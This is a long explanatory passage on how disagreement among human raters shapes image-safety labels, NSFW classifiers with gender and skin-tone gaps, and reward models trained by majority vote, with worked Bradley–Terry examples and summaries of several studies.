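Companies often collect only three to five ratings per image and average them. To see how much the choice of raters would matter, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels:

1. They chose a group, such as women, and put everyone else in a second pool.
2. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from each pool and averaged them.
3. They noted the images whose average was above the cutoff for "unsafe" in one pool but not in the other.
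4. They repeated the draws 100 times and kept the images that came up in at least half of the repetitions.

Panels of women flagged between 9 and 14 images of each kind that panels of men passed. For explicit images, this was less than 5% of the 300. The women also flagged most of the images that the men flagged. South Asian panels flagged several explicit images that panels of everyone else passed, and age made little difference. Ethnicity mattered more for bias, where South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that the other raters passed.

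The results for ethnic groups are less reliable than 100 repetitions might suggest. Each image has only about six ratings from South Asian raters, so drawing five of them selects nearly the same people every time. An image could pass the 50% test because of who happened to rate it, and another six South Asian raters might have rated it differently. Some randomly chosen groups of six would also differ from everyone else, but the simulation doesn't include any for comparison.

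The simulation also leaves out most of the effect of chance, because it keeps only differences that recur. If 60% of people would call a swimwear photograph suggestive, a random panel of five would still have a majority for "not suggestive" about 32% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. If a company recruited from a group in which 65% would call the photograph suggestive, the chance of a "suggestive" majority would rise only from 68% to 76%.

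For borderline sexual images, adding raters would probably make labels more consistent than changing the mix of raters would. But it wouldn't remove a consistent difference between groups, so a company that recruited 500 men would get a very precise estimate of men's views only.

### Policy raters and safety classifiers

Rastogi and colleagues also compared the diverse raters with the policy raters and with two publicly available classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. LlavaGuard labels an image "safe" or "unsafe". ShieldGemma gives a probability of harm under each of several policies, and the researchers counted an image as unsafe if any probability was above 0.5. The policy raters judged 24% of the 1,000 images unsafe by majority vote, compared with 34% for LlavaGuard and 25% for ShieldGemma.

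The three often disagreed about explicit images:

| Kind of image | All three "safe" | All three "unsafe" | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (300) | 115 | 51 | 134 |
| Violent (250) | 87 | 21 | 142 |
| Bias (450) | 307 | 16 | 127 |

A developer's choice among these three methods could therefore change the label for 45% of the explicit images. The methods agreed more often on the bias images, but mainly because all three passed most of them, including many that the diverse raters found harmful.

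To measure what the three classifiers missed, Rastogi and colleagues combined the diverse raters' answers into one score per image. They took the higher of each rater's two answers, then used the most common result. By this score, all three classifiers missed a large share of the bias images. They missed fewer of the explicit images, the only category where ShieldGemma did relatively well. The diverse raters also tended to give high scores to the sexual images that LlavaGuard flagged.

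Calling these images "missed" assumes that the diverse raters' score is correct. On average, only about 15 of the 32 raters chose the most common score, so that score often lacked a majority. Using the higher of two answers also counts more images as harmful, since most raters gave higher scores for harm to others. The dataset was built to preserve disagreement, but this comparison reduced it to one label per image, and combining the ratings differently could have changed how many images the classifiers appeared to miss.

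Google didn't collect the policy raters' ages, genders or ethnicities, which also weakens the comparison with them. Their judgments may differ from the diverse raters' because of the policy or because of who they are. The researchers chose the images partly because these same policy raters had disagreed about them, so the policy raters might look more reliable on ordinary content.

### Telling a model to imitate a group

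If a language model could predict how a group such as South Asian women would rate an image, a company wouldn't have to pay them for each rating. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, that accepts images. They gave it an image and its prompt, told it to take the perspective of one of the 30 groups, and asked for a score from 0 to 4. They compared its scores with the group's using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on how the images rank.

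The average correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.024 when the instructions didn't mention a group. Adding examples of human ratings made almost no difference. Each example paired a written prompt with a score, such as "beautiful secretary" with a 4, but didn't include the image the person had rated.

Much of the increase from 0.024 to 0.23 could have come from explaining the scale rather than from naming a group. The instructions that named a group said that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the others asked for a score between 0 and 4 without saying which end was which. A fairer test would have explained the scale in both versions.

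A correlation of 0.23 also doesn't show that the model imitated any particular group. If it gave nearly the same scores whichever group it was told to imitate, it could still correlate weakly with all of them, since the groups overlap so much. A better test would check whether the scores it gave when told to imitate a Latinx woman matched Latinx women's scores better than White men's.

However, even an excellent imitation would fall well short of 1, because each group usually supplied one rating per image and people in the same group often disagreed, which made the ratings very noisy. The model was also small compared with the leading models of its time, as Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment is a reason not to replace raters with a small model and a one-line description of a group, but it doesn't rule out better methods, such as training a model on the ratings.

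### What raters meant by "harmful"

DIVE's scores measure harm, and people can agree about what an image shows but disagree about whether it is harmful. Two raters may both see a naked woman, but one may score the image 0 and the other 4. Raters could therefore agree closely about nudity even if their agreement coefficient for harm is low. The Instagram survey had a similar problem because it asked what was "appropriate".

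Raters left 5,372 comments, which give some idea of what influenced their scores. Wang and colleagues found that when an image raised several concerns, nudity seemed to outweigh others, such as stereotypes or violence. They suggest that nudity is easier to flag because people see it as either present or absent, while stereotyping is a matter of degree. This fits the idea that nudity takes less interpretation, but the evidence comes from reading comments rather than measuring agreement.

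Raters also objected to sexualization in images that were not meant to be about sex. One wrote about an image of a secretary, "secretaries don't wear this. Why is it sexual?!" The prompt, "beautiful secretary", is in DIVE's bias category, so results for the 300 explicit images leave out at least some of the images raters found sexualizing. Some of the disagreement with policy raters over bias may be about sexualization.

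In their comments, some raters also treated distorted faces and misplaced body parts as disturbing, although the instructions didn't mention image quality. A classifier trained to predict the harm scores could therefore learn to penalize badly drawn bodies as well as nudity. Other raters judged the written prompt as well as the picture.

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label the moral concerns in the comments. Comments that expressed concern about "purity", a category linked to disgust, were associated with higher harm scores and slightly lower agreement. They were more common for prompts with words such as "naked" and "revealing". This might help explain why people disagree about sexual images, but GPT-4o was poor at recognizing the category. When tested on posts already labeled by trained people, it found only 20% of those about purity, and 69% of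 its purity labels were wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested whether women gave higher scores because the sexual images mostly showed women. They removed 350 sexual and gender-related images and again compared men and women on the gap between their two harm scores. The difference between men and women fell only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.140 points. They conclude that women were not scoring higher because of how the images portrayed women. The test only covers the gap between the two scores, not the scores themselves, but it suggests that the gender difference in DIVE is not mainly a reaction to sexual content.

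The most direct way to separate harm from nudity and suggestiveness would be to have new raters judge the same images on all three. Google has published the ratings but shares the images only on request. Commercial classifiers for screening photographs do score suggestiveness separately.

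## Image classifiers that score how racy a photograph is

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell tools that estimate how sexual a photograph is, and other companies use the results to decide what to block or show to fewer people. For The Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023), two journalists working with the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting, tried all three companies' tools on hundreds of photographs. The pictures showed men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involved partial nudity.

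The journalists report that the tools rated women as racier than men in comparable photographs, including photographs of exercise. But they don't explain how they matched the photographs, and they give scores for only a few, none of them showing exercise:

| Photograph | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | Not given | 96% racy | Not given |
| Two men in underwear | Not given | 14% racy | Not given |
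| Demonstration of a breast examination | Highest score for raciness | 82% explicitly sexual | "Explicit nudity" |
| Pregnant belly | "Very likely" racy | 90% sexually suggestive | Not given |

Only the underwear photographs allow a comparison between women and men, and those two pictures may have differed in pose or in how much skin they showed. The pregnancy photograph has no male counterpart, so its score is evidence of a false alarm but not of a gender gap. Amazon's label for the breast examination is defensible because the photograph contains nudity, but Microsoft's tool was wrong to score a medical demonstration as sexual.

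One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, ran a better-controlled test on himself. Microsoft's tool gave him a raciness score below 22% when he posed bare-chested in long pants, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was held next to him. Putting on the bra covered some of his skin, so the bra itself must have raised the score.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that her team's initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women. The article includes no figures from her team's check, and a handful of scores is too few to show whether the rate is higher.

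The journalists also suspected that high scores reduced the audience for photographs of women. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the photograph of women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the photograph of men got 655. This comparison comes from only one pair of posts, and LinkedIn did not confirm that it used Microsoft's raciness score. Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* found that Instagram gave priority to photographs of scantily clad men and women.

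### The 2024 audit of three NSFW classifiers

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured error rates on more than 22,000 photographs of people. They tested three classifiers that AI developers had used to clean datasets or screen generated images, not the commercial tools:

- NSFW-CNN scores an image in five categories, including "porn" and "sexy". The researchers counted an image as NSFW if its "porn" score was above 0.7.
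- CLIP-classifier builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in a common numerical form. Its developers trained a small network on top of CLIP with about 242,000 images. The cutoff was again 0.7.
- CLIP-distance also uses CLIP, but nobody trained it on NSFW images. It compares an image with 17 undisclosed NSFW concepts and flags the image if it is close enough to any of them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with this filter.

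The photographs came from two collections, GCC and MSCOCO, for which earlier studies had recorded people's apparent gender and skin tone. Leu and colleagues compared photographs of only women with photographs of only men. They treated every photograph as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
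| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged women in GCC about 28 times as often as men. Most of the flagged photographs of women showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera. The classifier flagged only one of 11,685 photographs without people.

The GCC figures probably overstate the errors. Software collected those photographs from the web with fairly loose filters, and Leu and colleagues mention that some of the flagged images had a more sexually explicit tone. If more of the borderline photographs showed women, some of the gap would reflect what was in the pictures. The MSCOCO gap is smaller but still more than sixfold for CLIP-classifier. The researchers didn't measure how much sexual material each classifier missed, so a classifier that flagged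 nothing would have scored perfectly in this audit.

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. CLIP-classifier's rates in GCC were 8.4% for lighter skin and 1.9% for darker skin. Photographs of lighter-skinned people were about eight times as numerous, and some of the rates for darker skin are based on very few errors. For example, NSFW-CNN's rate of 0.1% in GCC represents a single photograph.

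Age also mattered for some classifiers. CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of the GCC photographs of people who looked 15 to 29, 3.5% of those who looked 30 to 64, and none of the 223 photographs of people who looked older. CLIP-distance showed no steady decline with age, flagging 6.8%, 4.0% and 5.8% of the same groups. Leu and colleagues analyzed gender, skin tone and age separately, so if the younger people in GCC were more often women, gender could explain part of the age gap.

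### Later changes to the commercial tools

Both tests are now out of date because the companies have changed their products. In December 2024, Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* announced a new SafeSearch model that was due to become the default after 90 days.

HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), a guest post on a company blog, describes testing SafeSearch on 552 images in February 2025 and again a year later. The testers flagged any image that SafeSearch rated at least "possible" in any category. The number of harmless images flagged as racy rose from 5 to 366. Google switched to the new model between the two tests, which may explain the increase, although the post doesn't investigate this. It describes the wrongly flagged pictures as "benign mouse images", so the test can't show whether the gap between women and men has narrowed.

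Microsoft still documents its racy score, but a moderator on its forum said the company will retire its Image Analysis service in September 2028 (reply to CoreyK-2554, *Is Azure Computer Vision v3.2 READ API being retired in 2028?*, 2026). A newer Microsoft service grades sexual content in images as safe, low, medium or high. Its definitions put non-sexual nudity in "safe", and fashion modeling and "racy display" in "low". By those definitions the photograph of the breast examination should be safe, but the classifier may score it differently. Neither Google's release notes nor Microsoft's severity scale gives error rates for women and men.

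### How a split vote becomes a confident score

Suppose 60% of people would call a photograph of a woman exercising in a sports bra racy. If a company has one randomly chosen rater label each photograph of this kind, about 60% of them will be labeled "yes". A well-trained classifier that can't predict which ones were labeled "yes" will then give a new photograph of this kind a score of about 0.6, which matches the share of people who would call it racy.

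If 60% of raters would say "yes" to each photograph, and five raters judge each one by majority vote, 68% of the photographs get a "yes". With 25 raters the figure is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. The classifier's score rises too, although the raters' opinions are the same. Adding raters to a majority vote therefore makes the 40% who disagree less visible in the score.

A small team can have the same effect. If the same five employees label everything and three always call such photographs racy, each one gets a majority "yes" and the score approaches 1.

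The Guardian did not establish whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon combine ratings in this way. But Microsoft's 96% for the women in underwear can't be read as a prediction that 96% of people would find them racy. Sightengine, which sells similar tools, explains in *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* that an image score is the probability that the image contains what the model is designed to detect. Only its text scores are defined in terms of people's opinions, as how likely someone is to find the text problematic.

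The platform then chooses a threshold. Microsoft's *Adult content detection* describes a service that returns a yes-or-no answer and a score between 0 and 1, which developers can interpret as they prefer. A score above 0.5 doesn't always produce a "yes". In *Azure computer vision and text moderation scoring criteria*, 2JK (2021) reported that a picture of a flag scored above 0.8 for raciness but still received a "no".

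Google returns verbal likelihoods instead of numbers. In an early guide to SafeSearch, Google Cloud suggested removing only "very likely" images to avoid false positives, or reviewing everything rated "possible" and above to be cautious. A strict threshold reduces false alarms, but it can't recover the minority votes discarded when a classifier is trained on majority votes. A score above 0.9 from such a classifier means an estimated probability of more than 90% that most raters would call the photograph racy. A platform that removes only photographs scoring above 0.9 may mistake this for near-unanimous agreement among raters.

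A threshold's effect also depends on the model version. In the HUMAN Protocol test, the share of images that needed human review rose from 3% to 79% between model versions, even though the testers kept the same settings.

### Biased raters and other explanations

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Guardian that straight men had probably labeled the training photographs. She suggested that they might associate a man working out with fitness but find a woman working out racy. The article also says the raters may have come from more conservative countries.

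These are guesses, as none of the companies identified the raters in their replies in the article. Earlier studies give these guesses mixed support. Standards vary between countries, but stricter raters would also score photographs of men higher unless they were strict mainly about women. Female raters also tended to give higher scores than male raters in both DIVE and the pornography survey. But raters in those studies were judging harm and pornography, and neither study tested whether male raters find women racier than men in matching photographs.

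More is known about how the audited classifiers were trained, but it isn't clear that human raters labeled the images. NSFW-CNN's developers used a program that gathers NSFW images from the web, so the labels may reflect where each image was posted rather than a rater's judgment. CLIP-classifier was trained on part of LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, but its developers haven't said how they chose that part.

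CLIP-distance is the most informative case because it was not trained on labels for NSFW images. It still flagged women more often than men in GCC, by 1.4 percentage points, so a gap can arise without votes about what is NSFW. A likely source is CLIP's training on web images and captions. The gap for CLIP-classifier was 17.9 points, which suggests that its extra training widened the gap, but the comparison is rough because the two classifiers use different cutoffs.

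Correct labels can produce a gender gap if the training images are unbalanced. For example, a training set might have 1,000 racy photographs, 900 of them of women, and 1,000 neutral ones, 400 of them of women. Then 69% of the 1,300 photographs of women are racy, compared with 14% of the 700 photographs of men. A classifier can therefore improve its guesses by using gender as a cue, even if every rater was fair. This would fit the results of Leu and colleagues, who mapped which parts of a photograph most affected the score and found that CLIP-classifier relied heavily on faces, especially women's. In one photograph the woman's face mattered most, although the man beside her was wearing much less.

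Visible skin is another possible explanation. *Detecting Sexually Provocative Images* (Ganguly, Mofrad and Kovashka, 2017) describes existing detectors as simply measuring exposed skin, and therefore adds posture, gestures and facial expressions. Leu and colleagues think that exposed skin contributed to many of NSFW-CNN's errors. But exposed skin can't explain Mauro's result with the bra, or the photograph in which the woman's face outweighed the man's bare skin.

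The written rules may also differ for men and women. *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, lists an exposed female nipple under explicit nudity and an exposed male nipple under non-explicit nudity. Even a policy rater who followed that rule perfectly would label bare-chested women and men differently.

To tell these causes apart, researchers would need the individual ratings, the raters' backgrounds and instructions, and a count of the training images by gender and label. They could then have new raters judge pairs of photographs, one of a woman and one of a man, with the same pose, clothing and amount of skin. If the original raters scored the women as racier and a more varied panel did not, a classifier retrained on the new labels should have a smaller gap. If both panels scored the women and men alike, the raters would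 be an unlikely cause, and the researchers could retrain on equal numbers of women and men within each label. Editing only the amount of skin in a photograph would test the remaining explanation. GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm* recommends that reporters ask vendors who labeled their data and whether anyone has audited it, but reporters couldn't tell from the answers alone whether biased raters or unbalanced images caused the gap.

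### Separate labels for swimwear, underwear and bare chests

A company can also score specific features of a photograph instead of asking raters whether it is suggestive. Hive's *Visual Moderation* describes a commercial tool that gives separate scores for women's swimwear, women's underwear, men's underwear, shirtless men, cleavage, miniskirts and many other features. Each feature has a written definition. For example, women's swimwear includes bikinis and one-piece suits but not a wetsuit that covers the legs and torso.

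Hive has also kept a broad "suggestive" label, which covers all swimwear and underwear as well as shirtless men. Customers can combine it with the narrower labels. In Hive's example, a platform that accepts swimwear allows images that score above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and flags other images that score above 0.9 for "suggestive". Hive also counts kissing with visible tongue as suggestive, so this rule would allow a photograph of a couple kissing that way if the woman was in a bikini but flag it if she was in a dress.

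Amazon has also moved toward narrower labels. In an older AWS example, one image gets the same confidence, 83.55%, for "Suggestive" and for "Female Swimwear Or Underwear", so the broad label adds nothing to the narrow one. AWS (2024) then announced 26 new labels for images. The new version drops "Suggestive" and divides its contents between "Swimwear or Underwear" and a category for non-explicit nudity and kissing. Unlike Hive, Amazon still combines swimwear with underwear, so a shop that allows bikinis but not lingerie can't separate them with that label alone.

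With narrow labels, raters mostly judge what a photograph shows instead of how suggestive it is. Two people who disagree about whether a bikini photograph is suggestive should usually agree that it shows a bikini. However, Hive gives no agreement figures with its definitions, and the film experts agreed more on some specific concepts than on others. Some of Hive's labels also require interpretation. "Sexual intent" excludes people wearing swimsuits "in non-sexual situations", so a rater has to decide whether the situation is sexual.

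Each customer still has to choose which labels matter, where to set each threshold, and how to handle pose, which a swimwear label doesn't describe. Customers also need to check error rates for different groups, because a swimwear classifier, like a raciness classifier, could learn misleading cues from an unbalanced set of images.

Narrow labels don't prevent a double standard either. Hive has a label for women's swimwear but none for men's, and a platform could block women in bikinis while allowing shirtless men. But the platform would have to write that choice into its own rules, where an auditor could find it without testing hundreds of photographs.

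## What a reward model learns from a split vote

Majority voting can distort a reward model's scores, just as it can distort a classifier's. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a love scene between two adults, and raters compare two replies. One reply is explicit, and the other fades out when the couple close the bedroom door. The two are equally well written, and 60% of raters prefer the one that fades out.

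### From votes to a reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the fade-out is σ(g), where g is the gap between its score and the explicit reply's score. For each vote, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that vote. If the developer trains on every vote, the average penalty is:

−0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(g))

When 60% of raters prefer one response to the other, the average training loss is smallest at σ(g) = 0.6, where g is the gap between the two responses' rewards. A model with enough votes on similar pairs, and enough flexibility to match the raters' split exactly, therefore learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

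If the developer sends each such pair to a panel of five and keeps only the majority's choice, the option that 60% of raters prefer gets 68% of the labels, as with the sports-bra photographs. The ideal gap therefore rises to ln(0.683/0.317) ≈ 0.77. With panels of 25, it would be about 1.7. If there were only one pair and one panel, the label would never vary, and the gap would keep growing until the developer stopped training.

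Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) proved a similar result for simple two-way classifiers in *How many labelers do you have?* A classifier trained on majority votes becomes calibrated to the chance that a majority is right, and its scores grow roughly with the square root of the number of raters. Training on every vote instead keeps the classifier calibrated however many raters there are. They also tested both methods on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph, and using every label improved both accuracy and calibration.

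Two different groups of raters could produce the gap of 0.41. In one, everyone is nearly indifferent and would pick the fade-out 60% of the time if asked repeatedly. In the other, 60% always pick it and 40% never do. Real disagreement often looks more like the second case. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings of chatbot replies often cluster or polarize instead of varying slightly around an average. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling ratings from people who use the scale differently produces a model of an average rater who matches none of them.

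### What training the chatbot adds

The developer then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. If the chatbot simply maximized its reward, it would always fade out, even if fading out scored only slightly higher. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% split, where the chatbot would never produce the response that the 49% preferred.

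Developers therefore usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the same chatbot before this stage of training:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), so for two replies:

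new odds = old odds × exp(g/β)

If the reference model is equally likely to write either reply, the old odds are 1. The fade-out then appears this often:

| Training labels | Reward gap | Fade-out at β = 1 | Fade-out at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% |
| Majority of five | 0.77 | 68% | 99.95% |

At β = 1, training on every vote reproduces the raters' 60% preference. At β = 0.1, the same reward gap gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% support becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1.

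A miscalibrated reward model and a chatbot that rarely gives the minority's preferred answer are separate problems. Training on every vote instead of majority labels would make the explicit reply about 36 times as common at β = 0.1, but it would still appear less than 2% of the time. Keeping majority labels and raising β to 1 would make it appear 32% of the time instead of 40%. Xiao and colleagues also show that the chatbot can misrepresent people's preferences even if the reward model is perfect.

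The reference model also affects how often the trained chatbot fades out. If the reference model already fades out 90% of the time, the trained chatbot will do so 93% of the time at β = 1, although only 60% of raters prefer that. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, the reference model often assigned nearly all the probability to one of the two. They suspect length is partly responsible, because each added word lowers a reply's probability. The even starting odds in the table are therefore probably unusual.

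The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward gives the same solution as halving β. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used values of 0.01 and 0.02 to train image generators, but its reward was a yes-or-no judgment, so those values can't simply be applied to the love scene. The percentages in the table also assume that training continues long enough to reach the solution. Stopping early leaves the chatbot closer to the reference model, but doesn't change that solution.

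Slocum and colleagues propose changing the objective by separately weighting two functions of the usual penalty, which keeps the chatbot close to the reference model and preserves variety. If the weight on variety is 1 and the reference model starts with even odds, the chatbot reproduces the split implied by the reward model. In practice, they got the best results with a lower weight, because quality fell when variety counted for too much. They suggest that some disagreement in the data is random error, which favoring the majority helps to filter out. Their method can't correct a reward gap that majority voting has inflated, so with majority labels from panels of five it would reproduce 68%.

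It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reproduce the raters' split when someone asks for a love scene. If 60% of users prefer a fade-out and the chatbot fades out at random 60% of the time, users would get the version they prefer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always fading out would satisfy 60%, and nobody would get explicit text they didn't want. Proportional answers make more sense for Slocum and colleagues' example, a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. The developer could let users choose how love scenes are handled, but a reward model that doesn't represent the split can't show that the choice is needed.

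### Reward models trained on real disagreements

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models handle split votes, using two datasets of ordinary chatbot answers in which they had found frequent disagreement. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers and could call one slightly or significantly better, or call the two tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so the researchers used a version that included them.

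They also counted how often each cause of disagreement occurred. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
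| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement over the love scene could be about taste, safety, or whether to comply or refuse. Disagreements about taste are common in both datasets, but those about safety appear only in MultiPref.

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every rater's label. Both started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then recorded the probability that each reward model gave to its preferred answer on pairs held back from training. A probability of 0.5 would mean no preference.

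| Raters' verdict | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

Reward models trained on MultiPref were about as confident on split pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, and they were most confident when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Models trained on HelpSteer2 were slightly less confident on split pairs, by at most 0.04. Both sets of models were less confident on ties, so they could partly recognize pairs where raters saw little difference. But they could not distinguish pairs where raters saw a clear difference and disagreed about which answer was better from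 pairs where raters agreed.

Training on every vote reduced confidence overall, as the derivation predicts. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.762, well above the 66.3% of the time it agreed with individual raters' choices. The model trained on every vote had an average confidence of 0.647 and agreed with those choices 64.8% of the time, so its confidence was about right on average. These comparisons are approximate because ties may count differently in the confidence and agreement figures.

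But the average hides errors in both directions. When all the raters who expressed a preference chose the same answer, the model should give that answer a probability close to 1. When four raters split three to one, it should give the majority's answer about 0.75, and when they split two to two, it should give each answer 0.5. The model trained on every vote gave the higher-scoring answer a probability of about two thirds, whether the raters agreed or split. That may be reasonable for the split pairs, but it is much too low for the agreed ones.

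Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small reward gaps could identify pairs that strongly divided raters. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority labels or on every vote. A developer therefore couldn't use small reward gaps to find the love scene or other disputed pairs. This result led the researchers to propose a distributional reward model.

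Developers use language models as judges to evaluate chatbots and sometimes to replace human raters in training, and these judges have a similar problem. When human raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, a language model judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. The rest were ties. The requests came from a collection of potentially harmful prompts, so they are closer to the love scene than to a dispute about bullet points. A chatbot that refuses whenever some people would object could therefore score poorly even if its developer chose that policy.

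### Why every vote was not enough

The derivation assumes the reward model has information about how raters split on a given kind of pair. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on new pairs, so the models had to predict the split from the text. Many disagreements were about length or format. A model might learn that raters usually prefer longer answers, then apply the same moderate gap to every pair that differs in length, including pairs on which all raters agree. That would explain why agreed and split pairs got nearly the same probability, but the experiment didn't test this.

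More pairs might help, even with fewer votes on each. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that one vote per pair can be enough, in theory, to teach a model what share of people would prefer each answer. Li and colleagues then trained one version of a language model judge on 50,000 pairs with one label each and another on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The version trained on more pairs predicted the shares more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.076 compared with 0.097. But they trained each version with a different method, and the labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash imitating various people, so the experiment is only weak evidence for how a developer should use human raters.

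Even unlimited votes can't remove another limitation, which is that a Bradley–Terry model gives each reply only one score. Suppose raters also see a third love scene, which fades out but is clumsily written. Nearly everyone prefers the good fade-out to the clumsy one. The 60% who dislike explicit scenes prefer even the clumsy one to the explicit reply, while the other 40% like the explicit reply best. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best fit is:

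| Comparison | Raters | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Good fade-out preferred to explicit | 60% | 76% |
| Good fade-out preferred to clumsy fade-out | 95% | 79% |
| Clumsy fade-out preferred to explicit | 60% | 44% |

The model is fitted to every vote, but it overstates support for the good fade-out and reverses the majority's preference in the last comparison. No set of three scores could match all three percentages, because the explicit reply would have to score almost as high as the good fade-out but lower than the clumsy one, which must score far below the good one. Slocum and colleagues mention earlier work that describes reward learning as a Borda count. This voting rule can rank an option highly because of its total support, even if most people prefer another option in a direct comparison. The explicit reply benefits in this way from the 40% who put it first.

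Here the model's assumptions don't match how people vote, which can give majority labels an advantage. Cheng and colleagues found that models learn faster when trained on every vote if the assumptions are right, but that majority voting is more robust if they are wrong. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels were more accurate on both datasets, but the differences were only 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points on roughly 500 pairs and could easily be due to chance.

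### Whether to discard split pairs

A developer could also avoid the problem by training only on pairs where raters agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using an existing collection of people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. From the comparisons with more than one rater, they made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same spread of agreement as the original data, and one chosen at random.

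The reward model trained on the full spread of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 other comparisons, and the model trained on low agreement was the least accurate. The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The full spread again gave the best results, measured by overlap with human summaries, and low agreement gave the worst. The reward model trained on high agreement was fairly accurate, but it did not improve the summarizer on two of the three overlap measures.

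Gooding and Mansoor explain this by the difference in quality between the summaries. Raters agree when one summary is obviously bad, so a model trained on those comparisons may learn to recognize only obvious faults. The reward models also learned to favor different qualities. On a separate set of summaries rated by experts, the scores of the model trained on the full spread correlated at 0.54 with coherence and 0.35 with factual consistency. The high-agreement model's scores correlated at 0.35 with coherence and 0.75 with factual consistency.

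For love scenes, discarding split pairs would probably remove many of the comparisons between good explicit and good non-explicit writing. The remaining pairs might train the reward model to score clumsy prose lower but teach it little about explicitness. Training only on split pairs could be worse, because an even split, such as the 11 to 11 vote in one of the summary comparisons, gives no signal about which reply should score higher.

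The test comparisons were a random sample, so they had roughly the same mix of agreement levels as the two training sets that did well. The random training set was also too similar to the set with the full spread of agreement for the experiment to show that careful selection is better than random selection. The experiment is stronger evidence against training only on the most disputed pairs than for any particular mixture.

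### When raters accept both replies

A choice between two replies doesn't show whether raters object to the one they reject. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that fades out before a sex scene to an explicit one, they might find the explicit reply offensive, or they might like it almost as much. The reward model learns the same difference in reward between the two replies in both cases.

In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged replies to 107 prompts about culture, language and local governance. Three people saw the same three replies to each prompt and marked each reply as acceptable or not, so they could accept all three or none. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted reply would discard the others.

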